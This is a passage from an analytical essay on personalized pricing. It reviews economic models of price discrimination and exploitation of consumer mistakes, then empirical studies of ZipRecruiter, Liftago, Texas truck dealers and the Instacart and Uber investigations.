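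Group A shows why a low price can last. Suppose another buyer with a value of €3 joins the group to get the €1 price. The seller would now earn €13 by charging €1, €14 by charging €2 and €15 by charging €3, so it raises the price to €3 and the newcomer gains nothing by moving. The price stays low because the group is so close to the point at which the seller would raise it that such a buyer has no reason to join.

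This protection weakens as switching becomes harder. If moving costs a buyer between €1 and €2, profit can rise as high as €30 and consumer surplus can fall to zero. Above €2, every outcome in the theorem is possible again, including perfect discrimination. The model also assumes that the seller must charge everyone in a group the same price, either because it lacks finer data or because the law forbids individual prices. It therefore doesn't cover a seller that can follow buyers individually as they move between groups.

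### Harm that needs no personal data

The other half of the case is that products and designs can do great damage even when they are the same for everyone. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, and everyone who buys a given brand gets the same cigarettes. A conventional slot machine draws each result at random, with the same odds for every player. Tobacco companies have aimed brands at particular groups, and casinos use loyalty cards to tailor their offers, but cigarettes and slot machines can do harm without customer profiles.

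A uniform scheme can concentrate its harm on vulnerable people without identifying them. Everyone in a casino passes the same machines, but most people play a little or not at all, and those who find it hardest to stop lose the most. Players sort themselves, much as Alice and Bruno did with the menu of metro tickets. This weakens the argument that personalization is special because it finds a person's vulnerability.

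Online examples are easier to measure. The economists Tom Blake, Sarah Moshary, Kane Sweeney and Steven Tadelis studied an experiment in which the ticket site StubHub showed some visitors its fees from the start and others only at checkout. Visitors who saw the fees late spent about a fifth more. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested *dark patterns*, designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Mild ones more than doubled the share of participants who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Both experiments assigned people to designs at random, so neither effect relied on knowing anything about the individual.

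A uniform practice can also do more total harm because it reaches more people. A hidden fee that takes €5 from each of ten million buyers costs them €50 million. A system that took €50 from each of the most susceptible 1% would cost them €5 million. The hidden fee does ten times as much total damage, though someone who cares most about the worst-off victims might still prefer it because each victim loses less.

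These examples compare different products, so they don't show whether personalization makes a given product more dangerous. A cigarette can be more dangerous than a tailored coupon even if tailoring makes every product more dangerous. The relevant comparison is between a tobacco company that advertises to everyone alike and one that can tell who is about to quit. The examples do show that equal treatment is not evidence of safety. A law limited to personalized schemes would leave most of this damage untouched, which is a reason to supplement such a law rather than reject it.

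### The industry's version

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association with an obvious interest in resisting limits on how the industry sets prices, makes a more optimistic argument. In *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, imagines a single mother whose shopping app knows that she lives in a poorer area, has not bought protein for two weeks and responds to 25% discounts but not to 10% coupons. The app offers her a discount just large enough to make chicken affordable, partly at the expense of a high-earning professional who pays more.

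Wagener relies on the rule of thumb that personalized prices probably increase total welfare if they increase the quantity sold. But total welfare includes profit. In the market of 18 buyers, perfect personalization raises sales from 12 to 18 and leaves buyers with no surplus. Much of his evidence, from airlines, Uber and electricity suppliers, concerns dynamic rather than personalized pricing.

In CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), Wagener answers two critics, Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer, who had argued that a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for eggs, and is charged $2.65, gains nothing by buying them. The six newcomers in group A are in this position. Wagener replies that shops can only guess what people would pay. A shop loses a few cents if it guesses a little low but loses the sale if it guesses a little high, so a sensible shop charges somewhat less than its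 guess. This is a good objection to treating perfect price discrimination as a forecast, and he supports it with a field experiment in which most customers would have paid less.

His argument from competition is weaker. He notes that American food retailers make a net profit of about 2%, and infers that they cannot be taking everything shoppers would pay. That is probably right, but net profit is what remains after rent and other fixed costs, so it does not show how far a price exceeds the cost of supplying one more box of eggs. It therefore cannot rule out smaller increases for particular shoppers.

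Wagener also cites Rhodes and Zhou's finding that buyers gain when nearly everyone buys, and says this describes groceries. Nearly everyone buys groceries, but many people skip a particular product when it is expensive. Wagener leaves out Rhodes and Zhou's finding that buyers can do worst when only some firms have data, which could matter where large chains compete with small shops.

The discounts do not necessarily go to poorer people either. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how the office-supply chain Staples charged online visitors less if they had a competing shop within 20 miles. Customers with lower incomes paid more on average, apparently without Staples intending it, because they were less likely to live near a rival. A pricing system responds to what people would do if the price rose, and a poor person with few alternatives may have to pay the higher price.

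### What the theory leaves to the seller

The favourable results depend on buyers knowing what a good is worth to them. If someone would pay €3 for a product that turns out to be worth €1 to her, and she buys it for €2, she gains €1 in the model but actually loses €1. When buyers make this mistake, bringing more people into the market is not clearly a benefit.

A more basic difficulty is that the seller has no reason to choose the division that benefits buyers. In the market of 18, the seller earns €24 from that division and €36 from perfect personalization. Haghpanah and Siegel expect a seller with detailed data and no restrictions on using it to choose perfect discrimination. In their 2013 draft, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris say that a company selling data to producers would want to sell as much of it as possible. They suggest that regulatory pressure or a longer-term business plan might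 instead lead a company to release information in a way that helps consumers.

Even a company with that aim would face a practical problem. Of the six buyers with a value of €2, the kind division charges two of them €1 and the other four €2. As Bergemann, Brooks and Morris point out, the company would have to assign people with identical values to different prices at random. Customers who knew their own values would have a reason to conceal them, and those assigned the higher price might not see the scheme as kind.

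A defender can reply that real sellers have neither perfect data nor complete freedom. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) studies sellers that remain partly uncertain about their customers, and identifies the conditions under which more data steadily raises or lowers a weighted sum of profit and consumer surplus. So better data need not hurt buyers at every step. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius still expect finer personalization to generally shift gains from buyers to sellers. Even if the difference is only one of degree, it can be large and could grow as the data improve.

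If the effect varies this much, regulators need a way to tell good cases from bad ones. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a partial method. An outsider who sees a monopolist's prices and sales in two periods, and believes that the seller has begun to divide its market, can calculate the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus consistent with the data. Buyers have lost if both are negative and gained if both are positive. If the range includes zero, the outsider cannot tell which happened. The method also needs records of what different people paid, and under personalized pricing the seller may be the only one who has them.

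## The view that it depends on what the system learns

A third group of writers thinks the answer depends on what a personalized system learns about its users. If a shop learns that a customer loves a product and charges her more, it takes part of a real benefit. But if it learns that she overestimates the product and charges her more, it takes money for a benefit she will never receive. On this view, these are different acts, even if the shop uses the same software for both.

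In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill (2019) divides willingness to pay into preferences and *misperceptions*, which are a buyer's mistakes about what a good is worth or will cost them. For example, two people with identical tastes might each join a health club and go once a month. If one of them expects to go every week, he would pay much more for the membership than the other, who knows how often he will go. Buyers can also misjudge the price. Suppose a credit card is worth $60 to a customer and has an annual fee of $50 and a late fee of $25. She will pay late twice, so the card will cost her $100, but she expects never to be late, so she thinks it will cost $50 and takes it.

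Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) reports that Bar-Gill finds it reasonable to adjust prices to people's income or their interest in a product, because lower prices for some bring in more buyers. He objects when one person pays more than another only because they are more biased. When the price equals the most a buyer is willing to pay, a well-informed buyer gains nothing, but a buyer who overestimates the product's value ends up worse off.

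A buyer who undervalues a good, however, gains even from a price set at the most she would pay, and a buyer too poor to offer what the good is worth to her may gain too. Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common than underestimates because sellers design products, contracts and fees to encourage them. But he concedes that buyers have limited budgets, so if every seller inflates demand for its own goods, these efforts must cancel out on average.

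Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, apply the distinction to products as well as prices. An algorithm that tells people with diabetes about a suitable health product may help them a great deal, but the same ability to predict purchases can hurt people who lack information or reason badly about what they buy. In a 2025 book, summarized in Harvard Law School's *Faculty Books in Brief* (2025), Bar-Gill and Sunstein compare exploiting biases to "a form of theft". In *Algorithmic Harm*, a response to critics, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms largely to greater personalization.

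### When one price protects people from their mistakes

Suppose a good is worth €5 to each of three buyers and costs nothing to make, but the buyers think it is worth €5, €7 and €12. A seller with a single price would earn €15 by charging €5, €14 by charging €7 and €12 by charging €12, so it charges €5. Two buyers overestimate the good's value, but neither overpays, because the seller earns the most by setting a price that the third buyer will also accept. With personalized prices, the seller charges each buyer what they think the good is worth, and the two mistaken buyers lose €2 and €7.

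Now suppose the buyers think the good is worth €5, €12 and €12. The best single price is already €12, and the two people who buy at that price lose €7 each. They would lose the same €14 in total under personalized prices.

| Perceived values | Scheme | Prices | Seller's revenue | Buyers' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5, €7, €12 | Uniform | €5 | €15 | €0 |
| €5, €7, €12 | Personalized | €5, €7, €12 | €24 | €9 |
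| €5, €12, €12 | Uniform | €12 | €24 | €14 |
| €5, €12, €12 | Personalized | €5, €12, €12 | €29 | €14 |

A uniform price protects mistaken buyers only if enough other buyers would refuse a high price. When a large mistake is common, the seller raises the uniform price to exploit it. Personalization then does not add to the buyers' loss, and in the second market it creates value, because the first buyer now gets a good that costs nothing to make.

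Unlike the 18 well-informed buyers in the earlier market, buyers in these markets can end up with losses, but the every-case reading still fails when buyers make mistakes. If the three buyers think the good is worth €6, €12 and €12, a uniform price of €12 leaves two of them with a combined loss of €14. A seller might instead put the first buyer in a group with one of the others. Prices of €6 and €12 would be equally profitable in that group. If the seller chose €6, the three buyers' combined loss would fall to €9.

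In the first market, personalization moves €9 from buyers to the seller without destroying any value. Bar-Gill adds that personalization can also be wasteful when production is costly. If each unit cost €6 to make, nobody ought to buy a good worth €5. A seller with one price would charge €12 and make one sale, which wastes €1. With personalized prices, the seller would also sell to the buyer who thinks the good is worth €7, doubling the waste to €2.

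### Why a bank wants to know who makes mistakes

A firm that knows about a customer's mistakes may change the whole contract. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) imagine a monopolist bank that charges one fee for an account and another for each unit of overdraft. An account without overdrafts is worth $3 to every customer, and neither service costs the bank anything. At any overdraft fee, some customers overdraw by two more units than the rest.

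Heavy users of overdrafts may overdraw because they value the convenience. In that case, a bank that can identify them drops their overdraft fee to zero and charges them $11 for the account, compared with $5 for everyone else. It drops the fee because discouraging overdrafts would shrink the benefit it can charge for. Personalization prevents that loss, although the heavy users may end up worse off than before.

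Or they may overdraw by mistake, for instance by mistiming a bill. Heidhues and Kőszegi call such customers *naive* and those who predict their own behaviour correctly *sophisticated*. Naive customers neither expect nor benefit from the two extra units, so they won't pay more for an account than sophisticated customers would. The bank can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee.

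If that fee is a, each naive customer pays 2a more than she expected. But a higher fee also leads every customer to plan fewer useful overdrafts. This lowers the total that each is willing to pay the bank by a²/2. If a share α of customers is naive, the bank's profit per account is

5 − a²/2 + 2αa,

which is highest when a = 2α. The fee is therefore $1 when half the customers are naive and the bank can't tell who they are. If it can, it charges naive customers $2 and sophisticated ones nothing. A bank that is certain to collect the unexpected payment is willing to destroy more value in order to increase it.

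Competition doesn't solve the problem. Banks compete on the account fee, which customers understand, but no bank can attract a naive customer by cutting charges she doesn't expect to pay. The overdraft fee therefore stays the same, and banks spend the proceeds on winning customers. If half the customers are naive and competition is perfect, banks pay $2 to everyone who opens an account. The table follows from Heidhues and Kőszegi's formulas.

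| Half the customers naive | Monopoly, one offer | Monopoly, separate offers | Competition, one offer | Competition, separate offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated customer's gain | $0 | $0 | $5.50 | $5 |
| Naive customer's gain | −$2 | −$4 | $3.50 | $3 |
| Average profit per account | $5.50 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| Average total value per account | $4.50 | $4 | $4.50 | $4 |

Under competition, separate offers hurt both groups without raising the banks' profits. Naive customers pay a higher overdraft fee, and sophisticated customers lose the $2 subsidy they got from naive customers' mistakes. In the example of the two shops, personalization lowered prices because the shops competed over a price that every buyer could see, but here it raises a charge that some buyers don't foresee.

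### The condition for a loss of total value

Whether such discrimination lowers total value in other markets depends on how quickly the waste grows. Let A be the unexpected payment that a firm extracts from each naive customer, and let k(A) be the value destroyed per customer. The firm raises A until the extra waste equals the share of customers who will pay, so

k′(A) = α.

Waste therefore increases with α at the rate k′(A)/k″(A). If this ratio rises with A, each increase in the share of naive customers adds more waste than the last. Separating customers then adds more waste in the naive group than it removes in the sophisticated one. At the bank, waste is 2α² per account, or $0.50 in a mixed group that is half naive. After separation, it is $2 for naive customers and nothing for the others, an average of $1.

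Heidhues and Kőszegi consider the condition weak. They suggest testing it by observing how unexpected charges respond to taxes, but knew of no estimates. The evidence is better for their main application, consumer credit. Borrowers plan to repay early, but naive ones put it off, and lenders make loans too large in order to collect more interest. In this market, separating borrowers lowers total value if people are *prudent*, meaning they save more when the future is less certain, as most people appear to do.

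The condition applies when the waste affects naive and sophisticated customers alike, which isn't always the case. On a phone plan with high charges for extra minutes, sophisticated callers skip calls to stay within their allowance, while naive callers talk as usual and get a surprise bill. A provider that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would drop the charges for sophisticated callers, who would then stop skipping calls. This would maximize total value, even though a monopolist would charge naive callers more.

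A car dealer that sells useless rustproofing gains nothing from knowing which customers are naive. Like the casino, it can offer the treatment to everyone and let customers sort themselves, since sophisticated buyers will decline.

Total value can therefore rise, fall or stay the same, but Heidhues and Kőszegi show that discrimination based on naivety never makes everyone better off. Under monopoly, it either changes nothing or hurts some naive customers. Under competition, it always hurts some sophisticated customers. Naive customers can gain under competition if they lose more by subsidizing others than by paying higher fees.

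The model is better evidence of firms' incentives than of their behavior. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence is limited, and cite research by Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar, who found that credit card companies sent less educated people offers with lower introductory rates and higher late fees. This fits the theory, but education may also be related to how people use credit or how often they default.

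### Products that look better than they are

People can learn from their mistakes, but a platform can influence what they learn by choosing which products they try. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model this using *glossiness*, their term for attributes that make a product appear better than it is. Attractive packaging and delayed costs are examples. An earlier version of the article, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), sets out the model in detail:

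1. A platform has several products. A good one is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0. The user starts with a belief about how likely each product is to be good.
2. At each moment the platform offers one product at a price equal to that probability, which is the most the user will pay.
3. A user of a bad product normally discovers its quality after a random delay. Until then, her confidence grows and the platform raises the price.
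4. Some bad products start out glossy. The gloss hides their faults until it wears off, also after a random delay. The user knows that some products are glossy, but not which ones.
5. Without extra data, the platform doesn't know either. It offers the product that the user rates most highly until she discovers that it is bad, then moves to the next.
6. With data about similar users, the platform knows which products started out glossy and are therefore bad. The user doesn't realize that it has this knowledge, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers.

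Suppose the user thinks each product has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy. She is willing to pay 1/2 for any of them. A glossy product is worthless, so she loses 1/2 on it. A non-glossy product has a 2/3 chance of being good, so she gains 1/6 on average. If the platform knows no more than she does, it offers three non-glossy products for every glossy one, so at the outset she breaks even on average.

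If gloss fades quickly, a platform with data steers the user away from glossy products, since she would soon stop buying them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *helpfulness effect*. If gloss lasts, the platform prefers glossy products, because she will find nothing wrong for a long time and the price can keep rising. This is the *manipulation effect*. It does more damage the longer the gloss lasts, since the user takes longer to discover that the product is worthless.

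Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the platform has better information, users are better off on average if gloss fades fast enough, and worse off if it fades slowly enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases. The theorems don't cover intermediate speeds.

A larger catalogue can hurt the user because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy product. In the example, the chance that at least one product starts out glossy is 25% with one product, 44% with two and 94% with ten. Each extra product lowers the user's average welfare if gloss lasts long enough, she rates all the products about equally at the start, and the platform already has enough of them. Ordinarily, a wider choice helps buyers or at least doesn't harm them.

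These results depend on the user suspecting nothing. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her highest-rated product as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its information, but she would also lose its help in avoiding bad products. The model has only one platform, so it doesn't show whether competition would protect her.

### How much the system must know about one person

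The platform in this model learns from similar users which products will seem attractive at first, so it doesn't need to discover anything unusual about the individual. If a subscription with delayed costs misled everyone in the same way, the platform could learn this from its records of all customers and run a uniform scheme that puts the subscription at the top of everyone's page. Data about groups become useful when different products mislead different kinds of people. The platform also has to follow each user's experience, because it raises the price as her confidence grows and changes the product when she discovers a fault.

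Heidhues and Kőszegi note in a footnote that the effect on total value is the same if firms can't tell customers apart but learn from research how naive the population is as a whole. Firms then set a higher unexpected charge for everyone if they learn that more customers are naive than they had assumed, and a lower one if fewer are. Under the condition described above, the waste added by the higher charge outweighs the waste avoided by the lower one. So firms can do this kind of harm with a uniform scheme by learning more about people in general.

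Knowledge about individuals matters more in the market where buyers think a good is worth €5, €7 and €12. A seller that knows these three figures but not which buyer is which still earns the most by charging everyone €5. It can take the other €9 only by identifying the mistaken buyers. A system also needs information about the individual to exploit a temporary weakness, such as distress someone mentions to an AI assistant. Personal data therefore add most to the danger when mistakes are large but too rare for a uniform scheme to exploit profitably, which is also when Calo's argument about lost customers is strongest.

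### Preferences and mistakes look alike in the data

The main objection to this view is that a system trained on behaviour has data on what people do but not why. If one customer would pay €12 because she loves a product and another because he misunderstands it, their records are the same. Bar-Gill accepts this, but his argument doesn't require sellers to separate preference from misunderstanding, since they need only the total willingness to pay to set a price. The bank's heavy overdraft users also have the same demand at every fee, whether they value overdrafts or make mistakes. An operator could therefore say truthfully that it had never aimed at anyone's mistakes. Serving preferences and exploiting mistakes may be the same procedure applied to two kinds of customer.

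But a system can learn to treat these customers differently even if nobody tells it to look for mistakes. Suppose the bank tries several contracts on its heavy overdraft users and keeps whichever earns most from each group it can distinguish. Customers who value overdrafts will accept an $11 account with free overdrafts. Those who overdraw by mistake will refuse it, but the bank can earn $7 from each of them with a $3 account and a $2 overdraft fee. The bank would find the contract that exploits their mistake by trial and error.

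Other records can help separate the two. A health club, for example, knows how often its members turn up. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest comparing how customers respond to a fee change announced before they sign a contract with how they respond to a surprise change after they sign. The first response depends on how much they expect to use the service, and the second on how much they actually use it. They also cite research by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who could predict from two hypothetical survey questions which consumers bought the most overpriced loans. But an operator that earns its money at the sale has little reason to find out whether customers later regret the purchase, unless the answer helps it sell more.

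Some cases would remain disputed even with perfect records, because data on a person's behaviour can show that she changed her mind but not which of her wishes should count. In the credit model, a borrower plans to repay early and later prefers to wait. Heidhues and Kőszegi measure her welfare by what she wanted when she took out the loan, so they count the delay as a mistake. Someone who gave more weight to her later wishes might call it a preference.

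The objection makes the distinction less useful for classifying systems by their design or their operators' intentions. But a person who pays €12 for something worth €5 to her still loses €7, whether or not the seller knew she was mistaken. A rule that forbade only the deliberate targeting of mistakes would miss many such losses, because a system that maximizes sales can cause them as a by-product. The distinction works better for judging results, but that requires measuring what people actually gain from what they buy.

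Bar-Gill proposes capping prices for each person to cancel the effect of their misperceptions or, as a milder alternative, having sellers tell each customer what benefit to expect. A regulator setting such a cap would need to know more than the seller does, because the seller needs to discover only that a customer will pay €12, while the regulator has to discover that the good is worth €5 to her. Sunstein and Bar-Gill acknowledge that their preferred approaches face feasibility problems. Asking customers for consent to use their data isn't an easy substitute. In further work that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe, naive customers agreed too readily because they didn't understand that the firm would use the information to exploit them.

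## Do personalized prices cost consumers more in practice?

In theory, personalized prices can help or hurt buyers, so only evidence from real markets can show which happens more often. Such evidence is scarce because companies seldom let outsiders vary their prices, and a researcher who sees only what people paid can't tell what they would have paid under another scheme. The most detailed evidence comes from a job board, a taxi app and truck dealerships. In each case, the estimated effect on consumers depends partly on a model of how buyers behave.

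### The ZipRecruiter experiments

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. Small employers were paying $99. In September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who signed up by only six percentage points, from 24% to 18%.

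The employers had already answered questions such as which state they were in, what type of company they were and what benefits they offered staff. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables and trained a model to predict how each employer's chance of signing up would fall as the price rose. They used the model to calculate the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each employer. Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is a good stand-in for profit.

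| Pricing | Share who sign up | Revenue per employer | Consumer surplus per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices from $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personal prices raise expected profit by 19% and lower consumer surplus by 25%, even though 63% of employers would see a price below $327. Consumer surplus falls because the increases are much larger than the savings. The median personal price is $277, a saving of $50 a month, but about a quarter of the prices are above $399, and many are above $1,000. An employer that still buys at $1,000 pays $673 more than before, which cancels out the savings of 13 employers who pay $50 less. ZipRecruiter gains from both groups, since it keeps customers who would have left at $327 by charging them less and earns more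 from those who would have stayed by charging them more.

Dubé and Misra count the 63% of employers who get a lower price under personalized pricing as better off. But only about 12% of employers sign up under either personalized or uniform pricing, so most of that 63% turn the lower price down.

The 25% loss depends heavily on the highest prices, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Nobody in the first experiment saw a price above $399, so predictions above that are extrapolations. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. With a cap at that level, profit still rises by 8% and consumer surplus falls by only 2%. By these figures, total value rises by about $1 per employer with the cap, instead of falling by about $16.

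Whether personalized prices leave consumers worse off can also depend on how gains and losses are added up. The employers who lose tend to be larger, with full-time staff and generous benefits, while small companies with part-time staff tend to gain. Dubé and Misra calculated two averages of surplus that give more weight to employers with little of it. Even without the cap, personalization raised one average by 1% and the other by 39%.

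In the second experiment, a new set of small employers each saw a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personal price of up to $499. Average revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices, close to the $41.05 the model had predicted for them. Personal prices brought in 10% more than the $249 price, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The experiment recorded only sales, so the effect on consumer surplus is still the model's estimate.

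Using $327 as the benchmark makes personalization look better, but ZipRecruiter never charged everyone that much. A month after the first experiment, it raised its standard price from $99 to $249. Compared with a uniform price of $249, capped personal prices lower consumer surplus by 11%, and no personal price was below the original $99. The lasting change for customers was the uniform increase of about 150%, which ZipRecruiter made after learning how little its customers as a whole reacted to price.

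### Why more data did not always make things worse

Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if ZipRecruiter could use only some of its data on employers. They sorted the employers' answers into six groups, such as location and job category, and tested 62 combinations. Every combination left employers as a whole with less surplus than the uniform price did, ranging from about 70% to 87% of it. Using all six groups left them with 75%, so some restrictions on data would have made employers worse off than no restriction at all.

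For example, prices based only on staff benefits cost employers almost $1 more, on average, than prices that also reflected company type and the number of vacancies. A plausible explanation is that a seller who knows only that a company offers good benefits will charge it a high price. If the seller also learns that the company is tiny, it may lower the price because such companies leave at the higher one. Another fact may instead show that a customer would pay more. Letting ZipRecruiter use location or job category reduced surplus. As in the theory of market segmentation, the effect of a new fact depends on which buyers it lets the seller tell apart.

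This is a problem for privacy rules meant to lower prices by removing only some kinds of data. It is less of a problem for a ban on personalized prices, because uniform pricing gave employers more total surplus than any of the 62 alternatives.

ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, which limits how far the results apply to households. A company that will pay more for job candidates may value a new employee more, and it is less likely than a person to buy out of loneliness or distress. The employers also gave their information knowingly and had a reason to be truthful, since ZipRecruiter used it to match them with candidates. Dubé and Misra used no browsing records, so their results show that a sign-up form can be enough to make personalization profitable. Earlier estimates of the profit gain were much lower. Dubé and Misra cite Benjamin Shiller, who found that setting prices by demographics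 alone would have raised Netflix's profits by 0.8%.

### Taxi rides in Prague

Similar evidence about private consumers comes from Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a 2025 study of the app by Nicholas Buchholz, Laura Doval and three colleagues. Drivers bid for each trip by offering a price and a waiting time, and the rider accepts a bid or declines them all. The data cover 1.9 million requests by 114,000 riders from 2016 to 2018. Many riders appear repeatedly, so Buchholz and colleagues could estimate how each of these riders trades off price against waiting time.

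Liftago didn't personalize prices, so Buchholz and colleagues simulated two changes. First, they had Liftago set a single price for each trip instead of using an auction. Liftago's profit nearly tripled, consumer surplus fell by about a third, and the share of requests that led to a ride dropped from 63% to 47%. They then let Liftago adjust the price based on each rider's past choices. Compared with the single price, this raised Liftago's profit by about 8% and drivers' profits by 13%, and reduced consumer surplus by 2–3%.

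As at ZipRecruiter, most people gained while consumers as a group lost. About 62.5% of riders were better off. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting time and fell by about half for those least sensitive to both.

In this market, removing the auction cost riders more than ten times as much as personalizing prices did. Microeconomic Insights concludes that the platform's power to set prices causes most of the harm, whether or not it uses personal data. The simulation assumes that drivers stay on the platform when their pay falls. This is reasonable for a small app that provides little of their income, but less so for a dominant one.

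Buchholz and colleagues also tested a uniform menu that charges everyone more for a faster pickup. The menu raised the platform's profit by 0.7–0.9%, close to the 1% the platform would gain by personalizing only on riders' impatience, and left riders slightly better off than the single price did. But most of the 8% gain from full personalization came from knowing each rider's price sensitivity, and the menu didn't reproduce that part of the gain.

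### Pickup trucks in Texas

Car dealers have personalized prices by hand for decades. Sagl (2024), in *Dispersion, Discrimination, and the Price of Your Pickup*, studied new pickup trucks in Texas from 2011 to 2019, combining sales records with data on the buyers and on each truck's optional equipment. Among 2,640 repeat purchases, buyers who paid a high price for one truck tended to pay a high price for another. After accounting for differences between trucks, Sagl attributes about 25% of the remaining price variation to the buyer, but demographics, including income, explain only 0.5%.

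Sagl infers that dealers learn about buyers in other ways, such as conversations, test drives and credit scores. The pattern might also have a simpler cause, since a stubborn haggler could pay less every time even if the dealer knew nothing about them beforehand.

To estimate the effect on buyers, Sagl built a model in which dealers know their customers' preferences and set the most profitable prices, then simulated a ban on price discrimination. In the model, personalized prices raise profits by about 19% compared with uniform prices and increase total value, but they hurt consumers on average. If dealers could personalize prices using only demographics, their profits would be 0.3% lower than under uniform pricing.

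In the earlier model of two shops at opposite ends of a street, competition made personalized prices benefit buyers. Competition among the dealers didn't have that effect. In the model, each shop's most loyal customers were the ones its rival most wanted to win over with a discount. In Sagl's estimates, dealers mostly agree on which customers are valuable, namely those who care little about price. They all quote those customers high prices and have little reason to undercut each other.

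### Reading gains and losses from prices

These studies needed either an experiment or a detailed model of demand, and regulators will often have neither. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, published in October 2026, presents a method that uses only prices and sales. One of its examples, with larger numbers, shows how the method works.

Suppose a seller with no production costs sells 100 units at €10 each. It then starts to discriminate, and sells 70 units at €8 and 40 at €12. To find the smallest possible gain for consumers, an outsider can reason as follows:

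1. The seller earns €480 from the group that pays €12. If more than 48 of its members had been willing to pay €10, the seller would have earned more by charging them €10. So at most 48 of the original 100 buyers are in this group.
2. At least 52 of the original buyers must therefore be in the €8 group. Each saves €2, for a total gain of at least €104.
3. The other 48 lose at most €2 each, or €96.

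Consumers have therefore gained at least €8, and a more exact calculation puts the gain between about €16 and €45. If the 40 expensive units had sold for €24 instead, their buyers would have lost €560 and the others could have gained at most €125, so consumers would certainly have lost overall. The outsider can work out both results without knowing what anyone else was willing to pay.

The method requires three strong assumptions: the seller has no competitors, demand stays the same between the two periods, and every price is the most profitable one for its group. ZipRecruiter's original $99 price badly violates the last assumption, since the company could have earned far more by charging everyone $249. A seller still experimenting with prices violates it too. In some cases the data will contradict the assumptions, and the outsider can then tell that something other than price discrimination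 caused the change.

### What companies have been shown to do

None of this establishes how common personalized pricing is. The FTC's study of pricing suppliers showed what their tools can do, but its staff did not measure what shoppers paid or verify several suppliers' claims of 2–5% revenue growth.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to publishing such early results, complaining in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". He was right about the evidence, although a study of suppliers could hardly have shown what their clients' customers paid. The inquiry was still open in April 2026, according to *When Pricing Gets Personal* (Hamilton, Collins and Olsen, 2026). In August, the FTC wrote in its draft policy on personalized pricing that the extent of the practice was "not well understood".

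Investigations of the prices shoppers see have the opposite weakness, because they can record price differences but not the reasons for them. The best-known is a test of the grocery delivery app Instacart by Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organization Consumer Reports and the advocacy group More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 shoppers in four cities added the same items to their carts at the same time. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) says that a box of crackers at one Seattle shop cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, a difference of 23%.

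That rules out an ordinary uniform price, but doesn't show that Instacart used personal data to set prices. Instacart said that the tests were randomized and used no personal data, and random assignment would produce the same gaps. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the program as a way to help retailers learn what customers would pay. If so, the shoppers were in much the same position as the employers in ZipRecruiter's first experiment. A retailer could use the results to set better uniform prices or to work toward personalized ones.

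Instacart's pricing experiments could cost a family $1,200 a year, according to critics cited in Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). If prices were assigned randomly, a family that got high prices on some items and low prices on others would lose much less. Instacart ended the experiments on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after news of the investigation broke.

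A later investigation of Uber and Lyft ran into the same difficulty. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked fares in March and April 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides*, fares fell into at least two clusters on each of the 30 routes tested and differed by as much as 163%. Uber replied in *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that the fares were for different trips, requested at slightly different times and priced according to changing market conditions. Clusters on every route are a good reason to investigate further, but only the companies' records could show whether a rider's data affected the fare.

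In a well-known case at Target, the cause of the price difference seems clearer, but it is less obvious that the price was personal. Target's app showed a television at $499.99 when the shopper was elsewhere and at $599.99 in the store's car park. The price depended on the phone's location, which is personal data, and the FTC draft includes a higher price for someone in a retailer's shop or car park among its examples of personalized pricing, though it names no company. But everyone in the car park may have seen the same $599.99, and an app that switched from online prices to shop prices on arrival would have shown the same two prices. If Target aimed to exploit shoppers who had already made the trip, it needed to know only their location.

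### What the results mean for the three views

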